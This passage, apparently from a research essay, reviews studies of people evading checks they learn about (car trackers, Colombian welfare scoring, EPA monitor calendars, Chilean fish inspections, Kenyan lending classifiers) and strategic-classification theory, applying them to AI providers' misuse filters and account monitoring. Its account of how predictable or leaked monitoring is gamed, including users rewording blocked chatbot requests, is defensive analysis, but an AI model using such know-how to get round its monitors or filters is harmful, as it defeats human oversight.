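B(1 − P) − JP ≥ C

where B is what the chop shop pays him, P is the chance that the police catch him or recover the car before he delivers it, J is the cost to him of going to jail, and C is the effort of stealing the car. When trackers are hidden, the thief has to use the same average P for all similar cars, so every tracker sold makes all of them slightly less attractive. When he knows which models have one, P rises a lot for those models and stays the same for the rest. Owners of other cars no longer benefit from the thief's uncertainty, and he may choose their cars instead. The device is just as dangerous to him as before if he takes a protected car, which is why the protected cars remained safer.

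Theft rates after the first year support this explanation. Owners then had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60% did. Nobody could tell from the outside who had renewed, so coverage was hidden again within the advertised models. Theft risk was 51% lower in a car's first year and still 44% lower in its second. Owners who had stopped paying seem to have kept most of their protection, although thieves may not have known that the service could lapse.

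The results for protected cars hold up fairly well. Theft risk for the chosen models was not already falling before the programme, and when Gonzalez-Navarro used distant states as a control group, the estimated reduction was still about 43%. But only four states had Lojack, so the margin of error in the first row of the table is almost certainly too narrow. The comparison between the two countries is weaker. In Mexico, thieves took more than half of stolen cars at gunpoint, people trusted the police less, and the programme covered every new car of a chosen model instead of 2% of all cars. These circumstances could explain some of the difference in who benefited.

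For an AI provider, a leaked list of unmonitored accounts would have much the same effect as Ford's advertising.

### Colombia's poverty score

Car thieves who know which models have trackers can only avoid those models, but people who know the rule behind a classifier can also change the information it receives. In the 1990s, Colombia started using a household census to decide who should get subsidised health insurance. Interviewers recorded each family's housing, utilities, education, income and household make-up, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified. Municipal governments ran the interviews and processed the answers, so local politicians could use the census to win votes.

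*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) describes two forms of manipulation. At first, when many people still thought that an interview was enough to qualify, some politicians arranged for more interviews around elections. Then, sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 onwards, far more people had scores just below the eligibility threshold than just above it.

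Honest scoring would not produce such a sudden drop, because families with scores of 46 and 48 live in similar conditions and should be about equally common. If someone lowers scores just enough for families to qualify, there will be too many families just below the threshold and too few just above it. Economists call this bunching, and it can reveal manipulation even when no single record is obviously false.

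In a 2010 draft with fuller details, Camacho and Conover used records on about 18 million people to estimate how large the drop at a score of 47 was each year. It was close to zero from 1994 to 1997, and was estimated at 0.02 in 1997. It then jumped to 0.87 in 1998 and rose to 1.68 by 2001. The first big change came within about a year of the pamphlet, and the later growth suggests that the practice spread or that officials got better at it.

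Most of the cheating apparently involved falsifying the answers rather than typing in a lower score, because Camacho and Conover usually got the recorded score when they applied the formula to the recorded answers. They also found about 415,000 people in groups with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records listed the same schooling, earnings, possessions, supervisor and data-entry clerk.

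Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003. That is equivalent to about a third of the people who should have qualified, and it cost around 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of the three million may have been genuinely poor, so the estimate measures how often officials got round the rule, which differs somewhat from the harm they did.

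The people operating the safeguard seem to have been mainly responsible for the cheating. Families could lie too, and there were stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children, but families from different neighbourhoods could hardly have copied one another's answers so exactly. The drop was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, and somewhat smaller where more people read newspapers or there were many community organisations.

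Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations. Colombia's deep recession in 1999 would have pushed scores down generally, without creating a sharp break at exactly 47. The same formula gave a smooth distribution of scores when applied to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, so the formula itself doesn't favour scores below the threshold. The share of interviews in poor and less poor neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady, which suggests that municipalities didn't interview their richer districts first.

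The timing is harder to interpret, because officials' motives changed at about the same time as their knowledge. As people learned that they needed a low score and that an interview alone was not enough, lowering scores became a better way to win votes. Municipalities already had the software that calculated the scores, so officials could presumably have typed in made-up families to find answers that gave low scores. The scores show no sign that they did this on a large scale before 1998. Perhaps they had little reason to, or perhaps experimenting was too much trouble for officials who were willing to cheat once they could just read a pamphlet. The data cannot separate these explanations. If the second is right, a leaked document would be dangerous even when a determined person could have worked out its contents.

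When Colombia started a new census in 2003, it changed the questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. Secrecy did not end the cheating. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found manipulation by individuals in the new census too.

### Air monitors with a published calendar

Someone who can't change a check can still beat it by knowing when it will happen. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep particle pollution below certain limits. Many of its monitoring sites collect samples only once every six days, because running a site daily costs about twice as much. The agency publishes the sampling dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements to examine air pollution on the other five days.

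The satellite passed over at about 10:30 every morning and measured particles in squares 10 kilometres on a side. Zou looked at the squares around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. On average, the air was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days. The difference was small, but pollution was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the monitored day. Weekly routines cannot explain this six-day pattern, because the monitored day falls on a different day of the week each time.

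Zou tested in several ways whether monitoring caused the gap. He found no gap around sites that sampled daily, or around monitors for hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit. He also studied 490 sites that closed. The gap there was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared afterwards, even though the EPA calendar still showed when they would have sampled.

The difference in pollution between unmonitored and monitored days was much larger when a county was in danger of breaking the rules. It was over 7% after a month in which fine-particle pollution exceeded the annual limit, and not detectable after a month of clean air. If unmonitored days are 7% dirtier, a monitor that runs one day in six understates average pollution by about 5.5%, which could easily matter in a county close to the limit.

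Local governments seem to have been involved. They face penalties when a county fails, and they can see from the monitoring results when it is at risk. Many issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. These warnings were 10% more likely to start on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. Some factories may also have moved work to unmonitored days. Large gaps were more common in areas with many makers of wood products, whose plants run at only about 60% of capacity and can easily move work to another day. Coal-fired power stations, which often run around the clock, cannot do this as easily.

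When monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters therefore seem to have cut their emissions briefly on monitored days, rather than shifting them to unmonitored ones. The published calendar limited the benefit to the days when someone was checking, and made the air look cleaner in the official record than it actually was.

More frequent checks may be harder to game. At sites that sampled every third day, Zou's estimated gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant. But the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, found that fine-particle pollution was on average 9% higher when sites on a three-day schedule were offline and 4% higher when daily sites were offline, as an official explained in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026).

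The published calendar cannot explain the 4%, because a daily site has no scheduled days off. Equipment might break down more often in bad air, or someone might turn it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tested for deliberate shutdowns by checking whether monitors stopped working on days when local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, the paper found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Part of the gap may therefore come from the local agencies that control the monitors and have little to do with anyone learning the schedule.

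The watchdog also reported that 35.7% of the intermittent sites had worse air on average when they were offline. Unless that figure counts only statistically significant differences, it is not evidence of gaming, because about half of the sites would have worse air when offline by chance. The watchdog did not accuse any particular site of wrongdoing.

The watchdog proposed giving the schedule only to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories, according to *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*, a summary of the report by the law firm Mitchell Williams. This would make it harder for a factory to look up the dates, but Zou's evidence points to local governments, which would still know them. For the same reason, he doubts that a random schedule drawn up at the start of the year would stay secret from local polluters. The watchdog's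 other recommendation, to screen the results routinely against independent measurements, looks more promising because it would work even if everyone knew the schedule.

### Metal detectors at airports

In January 1973, American airports began screening all passengers for weapons. Hijackings fell sharply, even though anyone planning one could see the metal detectors and knew roughly what the detectors would pick up. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined what terrorists did instead, using quarterly counts of attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their model allowed the number of attacks of each type to depend on recent numbers of the other types, so it could detect a shift from one type to another.

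After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists hijacked fewer planes but carried out more assassinations and more of other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors did nothing to prevent. Enders and Sandler found a similar shift when the United States strengthened embassy security, with fewer attacks on the buildings and more assassinations of officials outside them. Some of the new attacks probably did more harm than those they replaced, since most hijackings end without deaths and assassinations kill by definition.

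Other events make it hard to tell how much the detectors achieved. The United States and Cuba signed an agreement on hijackers in February 1973, weeks after universal screening began. Many earlier hijackers had wanted to reach Cuba, and the agreement made it a less attractive destination. Terrorism was also changing for political reasons during the 1970s, so some of the kidnappings and assassinations might have happened even without the detectors.

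The people the detectors stopped also had different aims. Someone who wanted a flight to Havana had little use for a kidnapping, so he might well give up. A political group that wanted hostages or publicity could get them in other ways, and it had the organisation to try. Knowing where the detectors were did not help either get a gun onto a plane, but the group could use that knowledge to pick targets the detectors didn't protect.

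## Randomised trials of enforcement that people could learn to avoid

In natural experiments, other things usually change along with what people know. Colombian officials learned the scoring formula at about the time low scores became a better way to win votes, and Mexican car thieves worked in very different conditions from thieves in Boston. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by randomly assigning people to measures that are easy or hard to learn. One of the most detailed trials of this kind concerned illegal fish sales in Chile.

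### A fishing ban in Chile

Chile bans catching and selling hake, a cheap and popular fish, every September while it breeds. The national fisheries service, Sernapesca, struggles to police the fishermen, who work at night in small boats from hundreds of scattered villages. In 2015 it focused instead on the outdoor markets where vendors sell the fish, and it let researchers randomise the inspections. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports the results.

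Vendors move between neighbourhoods in groups called circuits. A circuit might set up in one market on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays. The trial covered 106 circuits in five central regions, leaving out Santiago. The researchers assigned 83 circuits to inspections and 23 to none. Of these 83 circuits, 39 had a predictable schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine, and 44 had a schedule whose days changed from week to week. The researchers scheduled two visits a week for 34 of the 83 circuits and one for the other 49. Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and had to pay a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

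The inspectors' records could not show how much hake vendors were still selling, so the researchers also sent 29 mystery shoppers. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the markets' usual customers. They made about 900 visits to stalls during September and asked for hake even when they couldn't see any. The shoppers did not know which markets were due for inspection, and the inspectors did not know about the study. The inspectors recorded hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, while the shoppers found it at 26% of the stalls they visited, though the shoppers' figure includes stalls that nobody inspected.

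Sernapesca did not fully carry out the plan. It visited only 69% of the 83 circuits at all, and it mistakenly visited 22% of the control circuits at least once, mostly because they were close to a Sernapesca office. The results compare the groups as assigned, so they probably understate the effect of actually inspecting a market.

### Hidden and "frozen" fish

In circuits with inspections alone, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 17.8 percentage points more than in the control circuits. The share selling hake in any form fell by only 13.0 points more, with a standard error of 8.9 points, so a rough 95% range runs from a fall of 30 points to a rise of 4 relative to the control circuits. Inspections reduced the sales an inspector could see but may not have reduced total sales.

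Vendors had found two ways to avoid the fine. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind their price board and brought it out for customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed that it had been caught legally in August, before the ban, and frozen. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but according to the records of fines, inspectors seldom penalised it. Many vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that their "frozen" fish was fresh. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" hake.

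After the inspections began, 7.2% of vendors in the inspected circuits sold frozen hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. No vendor did either in control circuits more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one. In closer control circuits, 4% did one or the other, so news of the inspections had apparently spread. These observations are better evidence of evasion than the gap between the two estimates, which is only 4.8 points and could easily be due to chance.

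Evasion became more common as vendors gained experience. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it. Practically all of those in markets visited at least four times were doing so. However, fewer stalls were selling hake by then, so these are shares of a smaller number of stalls.

Sernapesca also tested an information campaign aimed at customers. In randomly chosen neighbourhoods, it sent letters, handed out flyers and put up posters asking people not to buy hake in September. Where this was the only measure, open sales fell by 13.3 points and all sales by 13.1, and no vendor hid or relabelled fish. Inspections made it riskier to sell hake, but the campaign made it less rewarding by reducing demand, which vendors could not get around by hiding fish. Combining the two reduced sales by about as much as inspections alone.

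The researchers found no sign that hake sales had moved to the control markets. Sales there were slightly lower among vendors who knew inspected vendors or bought from the same fishing villages, but these estimates are imprecise. Many vendors switched to pomfret, a legal fish that Chile does not overexploit. In Guerette's terms, this is benign displacement. Vendors could switch because they had a lawful product to sell to the same customers from the same stall, whereas someone who uses a chatbot to write scam messages has no such substitute.

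### Fixed days and surprise visits

The table shows how each kind of schedule changed the share of stalls selling any hake, compared with control circuits. About half of the inspected circuits also had the information campaign. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Schedule | Circuits | Change in percentage points | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 39 | −6.0 | −22 to +10 |
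| Unpredictable | 44 | −19.2 | −38 to −1 |
| Two visits a week | 34 | −7.0 | −26 to +12 |
| One visit a week | 49 | −16.2 | −34 to +1 |

Unpredictable visits reduced sales three times as much as predictable ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.036). The difference between the two visit frequencies was not significant (p = 0.28). A gap at least that large would appear in more than a quarter of such trials even if frequency had no effect. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak write that frequent inspection "backfired", which is too strong. The trial gives no reason to think that doubling the visits helped, but it doesn't show that it hurt.

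The true effect of predictability may well be smaller than the estimate. On average, a predictable circuit received 2.4 visits on 1.3 different days of the week, and an unpredictable one received 2.7 visits on 1.7 different days. It is a little surprising that such a small difference had such a large effect on sales.

Sales patterns within the circuits are consistent with vendors having learned the schedule. Sales in the second half of the month fell by another 9 points for each additional market that inspectors had visited in a circuit, even when the total number of visits was the same. In circuits with more than two markets, sales fell less in the markets that inspectors had skipped. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because Sernapesca chose which markets to visit, partly for convenience. The skipped markets also seem to have had fewer illegal sales to begin with, so they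 had less room to improve.

The polluters that Zou studied could look up the monitoring dates a year ahead. Chilean vendors had no published calendar and had to infer the pattern from a handful of visits. If they did so within a month, keeping a regular schedule confidential offers little protection when people can see each check.

Unpredictable visits cost Sernapesca about 10% more than predictable ones because inspectors had to be on call for longer. However, they cost an estimated $4.51 per hake saved, compared with $13.11 for predictable visits and $4.98 for the information campaign. The government chose to expand the campaign the next year because it expected vendors to find further ways around inspections, whereas it could repeat the campaign without redesigning it each time.

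### What a vendor learns from each visit

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, summarises two older theories suggesting that the design of inspections would matter. Mookherjee and Png (1989) showed that random audits are better than fixed ones when audits are costly and people can hide what they do. Okat (2016) argued that an auditor may deter more fraud by auditing less often, even if audits are free, because every audit gives the fraudster a chance to study the auditor's methods.

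The 2022 version turns this idea into a model of a single vendor. Let v be her gain from selling hake on a given day, Ω the fine, and p the chance of an inspection as she estimates it. Hiding the fish costs her c, in lost custom and trouble. If an inspector comes, hiding saves her from the fine with probability g. An inspector always catches open sales. Her expected profit is then

- v − pΩ if she sells openly
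- v − pΩ(1 − g) − c if she hides the fish
- 0 if she sells no hake.

If hiding is not worthwhile, she sells openly when p is at most v/Ω, the gain divided by the fine. Hiding becomes worthwhile only once g exceeds c/v, the cost of hiding divided by the gain. If p is exactly v/Ω, selling openly breaks even. Substituting v for pΩ in the second line then gives a profit from hiding of gv − c, which is positive only if g exceeds c/v.

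Once g has passed that point, she sells openly if p is at most c/(gΩ), hides the fish if p is between that and (v − c)/((1 − g)Ω), and stops selling if p is higher.

Each visit changes both p and g. She starts with a guess about how often inspectors come and moves it towards what she sees, which discourages her from selling. She also notices what inspectors look at, for example that they rarely open the coolers at the back, so g rises and selling becomes safer.

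Suppose she gains $20 a day from selling hake, hiding it costs her $5 and the fine is $200. Selling openly then stops being worthwhile when p exceeds 10%, and hiding is worth considering once it works more than 25% of the time. She initially guesses that p is 5%, and is as confident as if she had seen two visits in 40 days. Inspectors then come on four days out of every ten. After ten days, she adds the four real visits to the two imagined ones, which makes six visits in 50 days and raises her estimate to 12%. The values of g in the table are invented.

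| Day | Visits so far | Expected chance of a visit (p) | Chance that hiding works (g) | Profit if open | Profit if hidden | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0% | $10.00 | $5.00 | Sells openly |
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 20% | −$4.00 | −$4.20 | Stops |
| 20 | 8 | 17% | 60% | −$13.30 | $1.70 | Hides the fish |
| 30 | 12 | 20% | 60% | −$20.00 | −$1.00 | Stops |

An evaluation on day 10 would show that inspections had stopped her sales, but by day 20 she is selling again, even though she thinks a visit is more likely than she did on day 10.

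Inspectors visit another vendor on only three days out of ten. By day 20 she has seen six visits and puts the chance of another at 8/60, or 13%. She has had fewer opportunities to study the inspectors, so we assume hiding would work only 30% of the time. She would lose $6.70 by selling openly and $3.70 by hiding the fish, so she sells none, which makes the less frequent schedule more effective on that day.

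This advantage is temporary. Hiding can only work so well, and once a vendor reaches that limit, further visits only raise her estimate of the risk. In the researchers' simulation, frequent visits do better at first, worse between about the 12th and 24th periods, and better again after that. The Chilean ban lasted one month, so it may have ended while frequent visits were at their worst. A company that monitors accounts for years should care more about the long-run result, in which more frequent checks deter more people.

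The weekly data are consistent with the model. The two frequencies of visits had similar effects at the start of the month, and by the end vendors who received more visits were selling more hake. But the researchers had not specified their tests of the model in advance, and they discovered the frozen fish only after they had started collecting data. The model plausibly explains why the two frequencies had different effects, but that difference may be due to chance.

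The model also implies that unpredictable inspections are not always best, because spreading checks thinly can leave every place below the level needed to deter anyone. With the numbers above, a vendor who hides fish with 60% success gives up only when p exceeds 18.75%. Suppose Sernapesca has enough staff for a combined 30% chance of a visit across her two markets. If it splits them evenly, she faces a 15% chance in each and eventually sells hidden fish in both. If it puts them all in one market, she gives up there and sells freely in the other. With enough staff for a combined 40%, an even split makes her give up in both.

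A chatbot user whose request is blocked learns that the provider is checking and that this wording does not pass, which is much the same information a vendor got from an inspection. The user can also learn much faster, because he decides when to send the next request, whereas vendors had to wait for an inspector.

### Checkpoints and nurses in India

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, by Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, describes a similar trial of drunk-driving checkpoints with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan. As Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak note, that trial also randomised both predictability and frequency. Some police stations kept their checkpoint in one place, and others rotated it between several. The rotating checkpoints reduced accidents at night, while the fixed ones had no clear effect.

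A driver who knows where a checkpoint is can take another road, so learning is a natural explanation. But rotation also puts police on more roads, which would catch some additional drivers even if nobody learned anything. The Chilean comparison has a similar weakness, since unpredictable inspections covered more days of the week. Varying where or when checks took place worked better in both trials, but neither fully separates the effect of surprise from that of wider coverage.

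In a third trial, a measure failed even though the people it targeted had learned no way around it. An Indian health scheme, which Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster evaluated in 2008, monitored whether government nurses came to work and punished those who were often absent. Attendance improved at first, but health officials then undermined the scheme by excusing more and more absences, and within 18 months it had no effect.

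Random timing would not have prevented this scheme's decline, because the monitoring was still recording who was absent. As with Colombia's poverty score, the people running the system did much of the damage. An evaluation in the first few months would have made the scheme look successful. Most of the crime-prevention studies that Guerette and Bowers reviewed had follow-up periods too short to catch such a decline.

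### Paying Kenyans to beat a classifier

Police can move a checkpoint every night, but a classifier applies the same rule to everybody until its owner changes it. Anyone who learns the rule can adjust the behaviour it measures. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested how much this matters by disclosing the rule to some people but not others.

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through phone apps, which decide how much to lend by analysing how applicants use their phones. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018, later revised in 2023) reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that gave out rewards in a similar way. It recorded participants' calls, texts, battery use and other behaviour. In the main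 part of the experiment, the app offered them up to 1,000 shillings for a week in which their phone use looked like that of a particular type of person, such as a high earner or an intelligent person. The researchers already knew participants' incomes and scores on a reasoning test, so they could measure how far each payment was from what it should have been.

Some participants learned only which trait the app was meant to detect. Others also saw the formula in plain language, with a calculator that showed what they would earn by changing their behaviour. In one example from the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a week's payment was 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus another 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every ten calls made. Nobody who had seen a formula for one trait was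 later asked to guess a secret formula for the same trait.

The researchers compared two kinds of formula. The ordinary kind used whichever behaviours best predicted the trait when participants had no reason to change them. The manipulation-aware kind also accounted for how easily people could change each behaviour. To measure this, the researchers had paid randomly chosen participants for single actions in earlier weeks, for example, 3 shillings for each evening text. Texts were very easy to change, and outgoing calls were about 14 times as hard to change. Payment hardly changed the average length of a participant's calls.

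In the model behind the manipulation-aware formula, changing a behaviour by n actions costs a participant ½kn², where k depends on the behaviour. If the formula pays b per action, the best choice of n is b/k. The ordinary formula for income deducted 0.395 US cents for each text sent, and k for texts was 0.035, so a participant who knew the formula should send about 11 fewer texts a week. The manipulation-aware formula deducted only 0.107 cents, which should reduce texts by about three. It kept nearly the full reward for outgoing calls because those were harder to fake.

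If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the formula could correct for it by lowering all payments by the same amount. But people differ in how much they manipulate. A participant near the top of the range found manipulation about twice as easy as one near the bottom, so a low number of texts could mean either a high income or skill at gaming the app. The manipulation-aware formula puts less weight on the behaviours for which these two explanations are hardest to tell apart.

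Participants who did not know the formula were bad at guessing it. Those trying to look like high earners made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts than in ordinary weeks, both changes in the wrong direction. Those who saw the ordinary formula made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts, both changes that it rewarded. The margins of error are wide, and only the increase in calls comes close to statistical significance, but the difference between the groups is what one would expect if knowing the formula was what helped people game it.

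Björkegren and colleagues found that, across all the traits, disclosure made the ordinary formulas perform 23% worse and the manipulation-aware formulas 9.3% worse. Switching to the manipulation-aware formulas removed more than half of the loss from disclosure. The standard errors give rough 95% ranges of 11% to 35% for the ordinary formulas and 1% to 18% for the manipulation-aware ones.

The 2023 revision reports root mean squared errors in dollars for the two main traits. This kind of average gives extra weight to large mistakes.

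| Trait and formula | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Income, ordinary | $3.55 | $3.68 |
| Income, manipulation-aware | $3.53 | $3.48 |
| Income and intelligence, ordinary | $4.22 | $4.36 |
| Income and intelligence, manipulation-aware | $4.22 | $4.19 |

For these traits, disclosure increased the ordinary formulas' error by only 3% or 4%, and the manipulation-aware formulas did no worse. Their small improvements are probably due to chance, since each income figure is based on fewer than 100 participant-weeks. The much larger overall losses must come mainly from the other traits. The overall figures changed from 17% and 6% in 2023 to 23% and 9.3% in 2025 as the researchers revised the analysis. The ranking of the two kinds of formula is better established than the size of the loss.

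A designer might instead drop every behaviour that is easy to fake, or retrain the formula each time people adapt. Björkegren and colleagues simulated both with their Kenyan data. Dropping the easily faked behaviours also discarded useful information, sometimes so much that the formula did worse overall. The retrained formula nearly matched the manipulation-aware one after about four rounds, but then began to get worse. The manipulation-aware formula is hard to design because it requires knowing in advance what people will find easy to fake. When the researchers asked 171 people, including academics and local research staff, to predict this, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty.

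The experiment is a mild test of what a determined adversary could do with a leaked rule. The formulas were weak, since phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income. Participants also had little to gain, because ten extra calls earned them about six cents under the ordinary income formula. But they received the exact rule and a calculator, which is more help than most leaks would provide.

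Secrecy worked fairly well against people who had one week to learn the rules and stood to gain a few cents, but it may not work against someone with more time and more money at stake. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying which loans a lender approved, using 30 SIM cards to generate test cases. He worked out the lender's algorithm without any disclosure and took $30,000 in one day.

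## Theory of classifiers that people try to game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) examines how well a classifier can perform when everyone knows exactly how it works. The researchers thought secrecy was unreliable because information can leak and outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions, as the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards did. In one example, a school favours children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents who know this can fill the attic with unread books to improve their child's chances.

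The model is a game between a defender, who runs the classifier, and the people it classifies. The defender moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives 1 to those it accepts and −1 to those it rejects. Each person then decides whether to change their features, the facts about them that the rule uses. Changing from x to y costs c(x, y), and the person picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

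Anyone the rule already accepts has no reason to change. For everyone else, acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, a gain of 2, so they change if they can reach acceptable features at a cost of less than 2. The defender then applies the rule to the new features. A decision counts as correct if it matches what the person deserved before changing anything, since buying books does not make the child a better pupil.

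### A worked example

Suppose an AI provider offers a model with fewer safeguards to people who work in computer security. It scores each applicant's professional record from 0 to 10, and applicants' true scores are spread evenly over that range. Those with a true score of at least 5 are genuine, and the rest want the model for attacks. Every applicant gains 2 units of utility by passing and loses 1 unit for each point they add by padding their record.

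If the provider publishes a threshold of 5, every applicant up to 2 points below it pads their record. Attackers with true scores between 3 and 5, who make up a fifth of all applicants, then get in. The provider can fix this by raising the threshold to 7. An attacker with a true score of 4.9 would have to pad his record by 2.1 points, which is more effort than access is worth to him. A genuine applicant with a 5.1 needs only 1.9 points, so she pads her record and gets in. The higher threshold admits every genuine applicant and keeps out every attacker, even though everyone knows what it is.

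| Published threshold | True scores that pass | Wrong decisions | Average cost for a genuine applicant to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 3 | 20% (attackers accepted) | 0 |
| 6 | Above 4 | 10% (attackers accepted) | 0.1 |
| 7 | Above 5 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 8 | Above 6 | 10% (genuine applicants rejected) | 0.9 |

The fix works only if the provider knows roughly what padding costs. If padding really costs 0.5 per point, applicants will pad by up to 4 points, and a threshold of 7 will let in the same attackers as before.

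Hardt and colleagues proved that a defender can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples if the cost of changing features is "separable". Roughly, each set of features has a value, and the cost of changing from one set to another is the difference between their values. With arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule can take an impractical amount of computation. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, by simulating how spammers would respond. The method beat a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed the system only a little and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

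### What honest people pay

The provider loses nothing by raising the threshold, but genuine applicants with scores between 5 and 7 now have to pad their records too. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this the social burden, defined as the average amount that people who deserve to pass would have to spend to pass. The last column of the table shows this amount.

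They proved that, for a broad class of costs, raising the threshold to improve accuracy always increases the social burden, so the most accurate rule is not always the best one. In the example, a threshold of 6 removes half of the mistakes with a quarter of the burden of a threshold of 7.

The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose each extra point costs freelancers 2 because their work is harder to document. At a threshold of 7, their average burden is 0.8 instead of 0.4, and those with true scores between 5 and 6 give up because passing costs more than it is worth. The provider now rejects genuine applicants, all of them freelancers. Milli and colleagues found a related problem in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a lender that raised its threshold to prevent gaming would burden the Black borrowers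 more.

A misuse filter that blocks anything close to a dangerous request has a similar drawback. Misusers have to change their requests more to get past it, but a student also has to reword an innocent question that resembles a dangerous one.

### Hiding the rule

A provider that hides its threshold from attackers also hides it from genuine applicants. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models people who see some of a hidden rule's decisions, estimate the rule from them and respond to their estimate. The defender uses a rule designed for people who know it exactly. The "price of opacity" is the rule's error rate when people rely on their estimate, minus its error rate when they know the rule. If the price is positive, the defender would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

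Even a good estimate of the threshold can cause many mistakes. Say the provider hides its threshold of 7 and applicants believe it is 6.9. Only 1% of applicants have true scores between those two numbers. But all the genuine applicants with scores between 5 and 6.9 pad their records to exactly 6.9, and the provider rejects them. It wrongly rejects a fifth of all applicants, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points. If applicants had guessed 7.1 instead, it would have been only 1 point, because only those with scores between 5 and 5.1 would have lost out.

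Ghalme and colleagues found, in simulations using a large set of loan requests, that hiding a classifier's rule from applicants could make it much less accurate. Hiding the rule did the most harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer decisions to learn from.

Hiding a classifier can also reduce its errors. If a provider hides a threshold of 5 and applicants believe it is 4.9, attackers pad their records to 4.9 and fail, so the provider makes no mistakes. If it had published the threshold, it would have wrongly admitted a fifth of all applicants. Hiding the threshold therefore improves accuracy when the applicants who fail because of a wrong guess are mostly attackers, and reduces it when they are mostly genuine.

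This makes the argument for publishing much weaker for misuse filters than for loans. People who want to misuse a chatbot need to know where the filter's limits are, but most honest users never come near them. Subjects such as cybersecurity are an exception, because honest professionals ask many of the same questions as criminals and may have to reword them.

### Revealing part of the rule

A defender can publish some information about a classifier without publishing everything. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) consider a defender who announces a set of possible rules, one of which is real. People start with shared beliefs about how likely each rule is, discard any rule outside the set, and weigh their chance of passing against the effort of changing.

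In the worked example, assume the provider cannot change its threshold of 6. Publishing it lets in attackers with scores between 4 and 5, who are 10% of applicants. If the provider keeps it secret, and applicants think any threshold from 0 to 10 is equally likely, an extra point of padding raises their chance of passing by only 10 percentage points. That increase is worth 0.2 to them, but they lose 1 by padding, so nobody pads. The provider then rejects genuine applicants with scores between 5 and 6, who are also 10% of applicants.

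The provider could instead announce that the threshold is somewhere between 6 and 7. Within that range, an extra point of padding is worth 2, so anyone who pads at all goes up to 7 to be sure of passing. This is worthwhile only for people with true scores above 5, so every genuine applicant passes and no attacker does.

A provider that was free to choose its threshold could get the same result by publishing a threshold of 7. But Cohen and colleagues give an example in which partial disclosure works better than any fully published rule. Two-thirds of the applicants are genuine, and the others can imitate them by giving up three-quarters of what passing is worth. Under the best published rule, all the impostors imitate them, and the defender is wrong about a third of applicants. If the impostors instead know only that the defender is using one of two equally likely rules, and that just one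 of these would accept the imitation, they have an even chance of passing. That chance is worth less than they would give up, so they don't imitate, and the defender makes no mistakes.

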